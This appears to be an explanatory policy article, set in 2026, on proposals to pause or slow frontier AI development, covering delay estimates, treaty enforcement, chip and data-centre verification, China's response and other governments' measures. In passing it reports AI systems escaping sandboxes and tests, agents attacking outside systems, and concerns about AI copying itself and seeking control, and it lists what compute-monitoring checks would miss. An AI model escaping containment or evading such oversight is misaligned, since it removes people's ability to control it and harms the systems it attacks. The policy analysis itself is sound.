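Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argued that a driver who does not know where the edge is should stop the car, and he likened Dario Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to about 50. After reading Amodei's second essay, Häggström raised the 50 to 85 km/h.

The comparison holds only if AI developers cannot see danger coming. If evaluators could reliably tell when a model was close to a dangerous ability, companies could keep going and stop in time. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are a good reason to think evaluators could not yet do this. Scher and colleagues make the same point in arguing for an early halt. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control every use of it as well as further training, which would require much more intrusive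 checks.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to calculate how much time Amodei's measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he gives the median results of a model with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, proposed for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
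| Waiting period of 14 days, adopted by Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The waiting periods apply to each new model, so the delays accumulate. Lifland assumed that companies would observe them throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer waiting period, he also assumed that a law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. In his model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delayed dangerous capabilities much less, by only two or three days, because its researchers could keep improving their methods while the training run was on hold. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

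These numbers depend on a model of a process nobody has observed yet, so small differences between them mean little. But Lifland's main argument doesn't depend on them. He thinks researchers will need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that. He therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing.

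Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a decades-long halt would delay valuable technology for little extra safety. But his plan would leave most of the work undone if alignment needs ten years.

### Why others thought a halt unworkable or harmful

In November Amodei gave his reasons for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. In his September essay he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. If his prediction is even partly right, a long halt would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Under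 MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models for medical research but would miss whatever more capable ones could discover.

Amodei also described current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. That supports the campaigners' case, because it implies that safety researchers would have plenty to study during a halt.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company fears slowing down alone, though all of them might be safer if they slowed down together. A national law can solve this for companies in one country, but no authority can bind both the US and China. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that governments would not want to open their best software and hardware to foreign inspectors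 and would be tempted to cheat. Even if inspectors caught a violation, the other countries in an agreement could not force a large enough country to stop.

MIRI's draft treaty only partly solves the problem of enforcement. Members could respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with other means of disrupting the project. That might work against a small country, but if the US or China openly broke the treaty, the only effective responses might risk a war. The draft therefore relies on both governments believing that superintelligence would threaten them no matter who built it, which would give them much less reason to cheat.

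Some opponents think a halt would be dangerous even if it worked. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that any global authority strong enough to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their reply is fairly strong if superintelligence is near, but weaker if it is decades away, because governments would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

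A halt could also come too early. If it seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse to support a later one when they needed it. This objection was stronger in 2023, before AI agents had attacked anyone, than in 2026.

#### Should a company stop alone?

People who wanted a global halt disagreed about tactics in the autumn. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported a global pause, criticised campaigners who concentrated on getting companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He added that the two camps differed less in practice than it seemed.

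Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposed a middle course in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). One leading company would stop capabilities research, define the pause to suit its own organisation, and move the affected staff to alignment and products. If its competitors did not follow, it would resume training. The company would lose some ground but would not have to give up the market. Irving thinks this may be easier to arrange than a promise to pause once others do, because that promise would require a company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had stopped.

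By December no leading company had tried this. Anthropic's delay came closest, but Anthropic continued its research and did not make the delay depend on what its competitors did.

### How could anyone check an agreement?

In June 2026 Anthropic promised research into the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require. Governments can hope to check that developers obey a limit on training because frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and which only a few companies can make. MIRI's draft combines several kinds of check.

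| Check | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting advanced chips from the factory to the buyer | Large new purchases that a country or company has not declared | Unrecorded older chips, smuggled chips, and what owners do with their chips |
| Monitoring large data centres, including their power use | Large undeclared sites, and declared sites that switch from running models to training them | Small scattered clusters, and new methods that need less computing |
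| Inspections | False accounts of a declared site, and unapproved training methods | Sites that inspectors do not know about or cannot enter |
| Company reports, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research, including work that needs few chips | Anything that staff successfully hide |

Any count of chips has to include those already sold. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to look for these, because they expect the US and China to suspect each other of hiding some. They would also ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

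A rough calculation explains the limit. Suppose each H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would take this long to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

One hidden cluster is therefore not much of a threat. But a hundred of them, worth about $50 million, could reach the limit in a week if their owner could link them efficiently. Inspectors could miss a few clusters without much risk, but they would need to detect a government hiding a hundred.

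Monitoring a data centre is easier when inspectors are inside it. Power use can show that a site is large and busy, but not reliably whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Engineers are trying to build tamper-resistant devices into chips to report this, but the devices are not ready. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

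Better training methods would gradually weaken any limit based on computing. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would.

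This is why MIRI wants to restrict research. That part of its plan would be the hardest to check, because one person can memorize an algorithm and no satellite can photograph it. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would be less dependable in a country that jails people for revealing state secrets.

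In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought MIRI's plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. But they warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models. By September 2026, AI was leading part of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed in 2027 might need stricter checks than the draft contains.

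METR's staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could check a pacing limit inside the US, but not whether a Chinese company was keeping to it.

### China's warnings and its rules

Chinese officials were discussing AI's dangers in the same week as Americans. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

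AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces Chinese regulators' concern about loss of control to a safety framework of September 2024, which did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, the regulators added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. An expert commentary on their website mentioned risks to human survival. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

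In May 2026 China also issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. China allows developers to commission outside safety assessments but has not proposed placing evaluators inside companies, which Amodei wants. None of the rules that AsiaOne describes would limit how powerful a model can become.

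China had practical reasons for concern. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. Many Chinese companies also release open models, which they cannot recall.

But Beijing did not accept Amodei's plan. In the essay where he called for global coordination, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world and that the US should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. An editorial in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the US denied China the computing power that frontier AI needs.

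Some Chinese analysts had already doubted Anthropic's motives. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before it urged the world's AI companies to slow down or pause.

Talks with China made a little more progress. After a three-day summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel does not limit what either country can build, but it could help if, for example, escaped American agents attacked a Chinese power company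 and Beijing needed to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

### How far could the US slow down?

The US has far more computing power for AI than China. In November, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. If each site could devote all its chips to a single training run, a run that took 30 days in Tennessee would take about 430 in Inner Mongolia.

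The gap between what US and Chinese models could do was much smaller than the fourteenfold gap Epoch AI found between single sites. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A company can combine several sites, and it can make up for a shortage of chips with better methods or by copying other models. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

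Suppose the lead is still six months, and China keeps advancing at the speed the US used to. If American companies stop, China catches up in six months. If they go at half speed, China catches up in twelve, but by then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress. Either way, they have delayed themselves by only six months, so on these assumptions the US could not gain Amodei's year or two by acting alone without losing its lead.

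The real limit could be higher or lower. If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models, they would also slow down once American companies stopped releasing better ones. And if progress comes to depend more on AI systems doing research, which takes enormous computing power, America's advantage in chips could widen its lead. But a breakthrough in training methods could cancel much of that advantage.

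The US had room for more caution than it had shown by December. Even if every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay, it would use up only a quarter of a six-month lead. A halt lasting years, or the longer version of pacing, would need China's agreement.

Export controls make this harder. They help preserve the lead that would let the US slow down, but they are also one of China's main reasons for distrusting the offer. The US could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but if the talks then failed, it would have given up part of its lead. The US would lose less by testing China's intentions with Lifland's plan, since American companies could resume if negotiations failed.

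### What other governments had done by December

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Who is involved | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | No |
| UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework | 23 November | Addressed to all countries | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed 30 November | Britain, which will seek other countries' support | No |
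| European Commission investigations | Planned for as early as December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, the law behind them does |

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but a company could decide for itself when testing was appropriate. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

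UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel them to. Even if they met his November 2027 deadline, the framework would come after the period in which Amodei feared a much more destructive swarm of agents.

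Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham hoped to secure it in 2027, when Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies. The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because both the US and China belong to it. However, its agreements are not legally binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles before a British AI law, so Britain would have no such law for the time being.

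The European Commission can do more. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let it inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than California could impose for a violation of its law. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in an article summarised by Reuters, that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' attacks on outside systems.

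The Commission could still lose on whether the AI Act applies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, Europe could keep a dangerous model off its market but do little about one still in an American company's laboratory.
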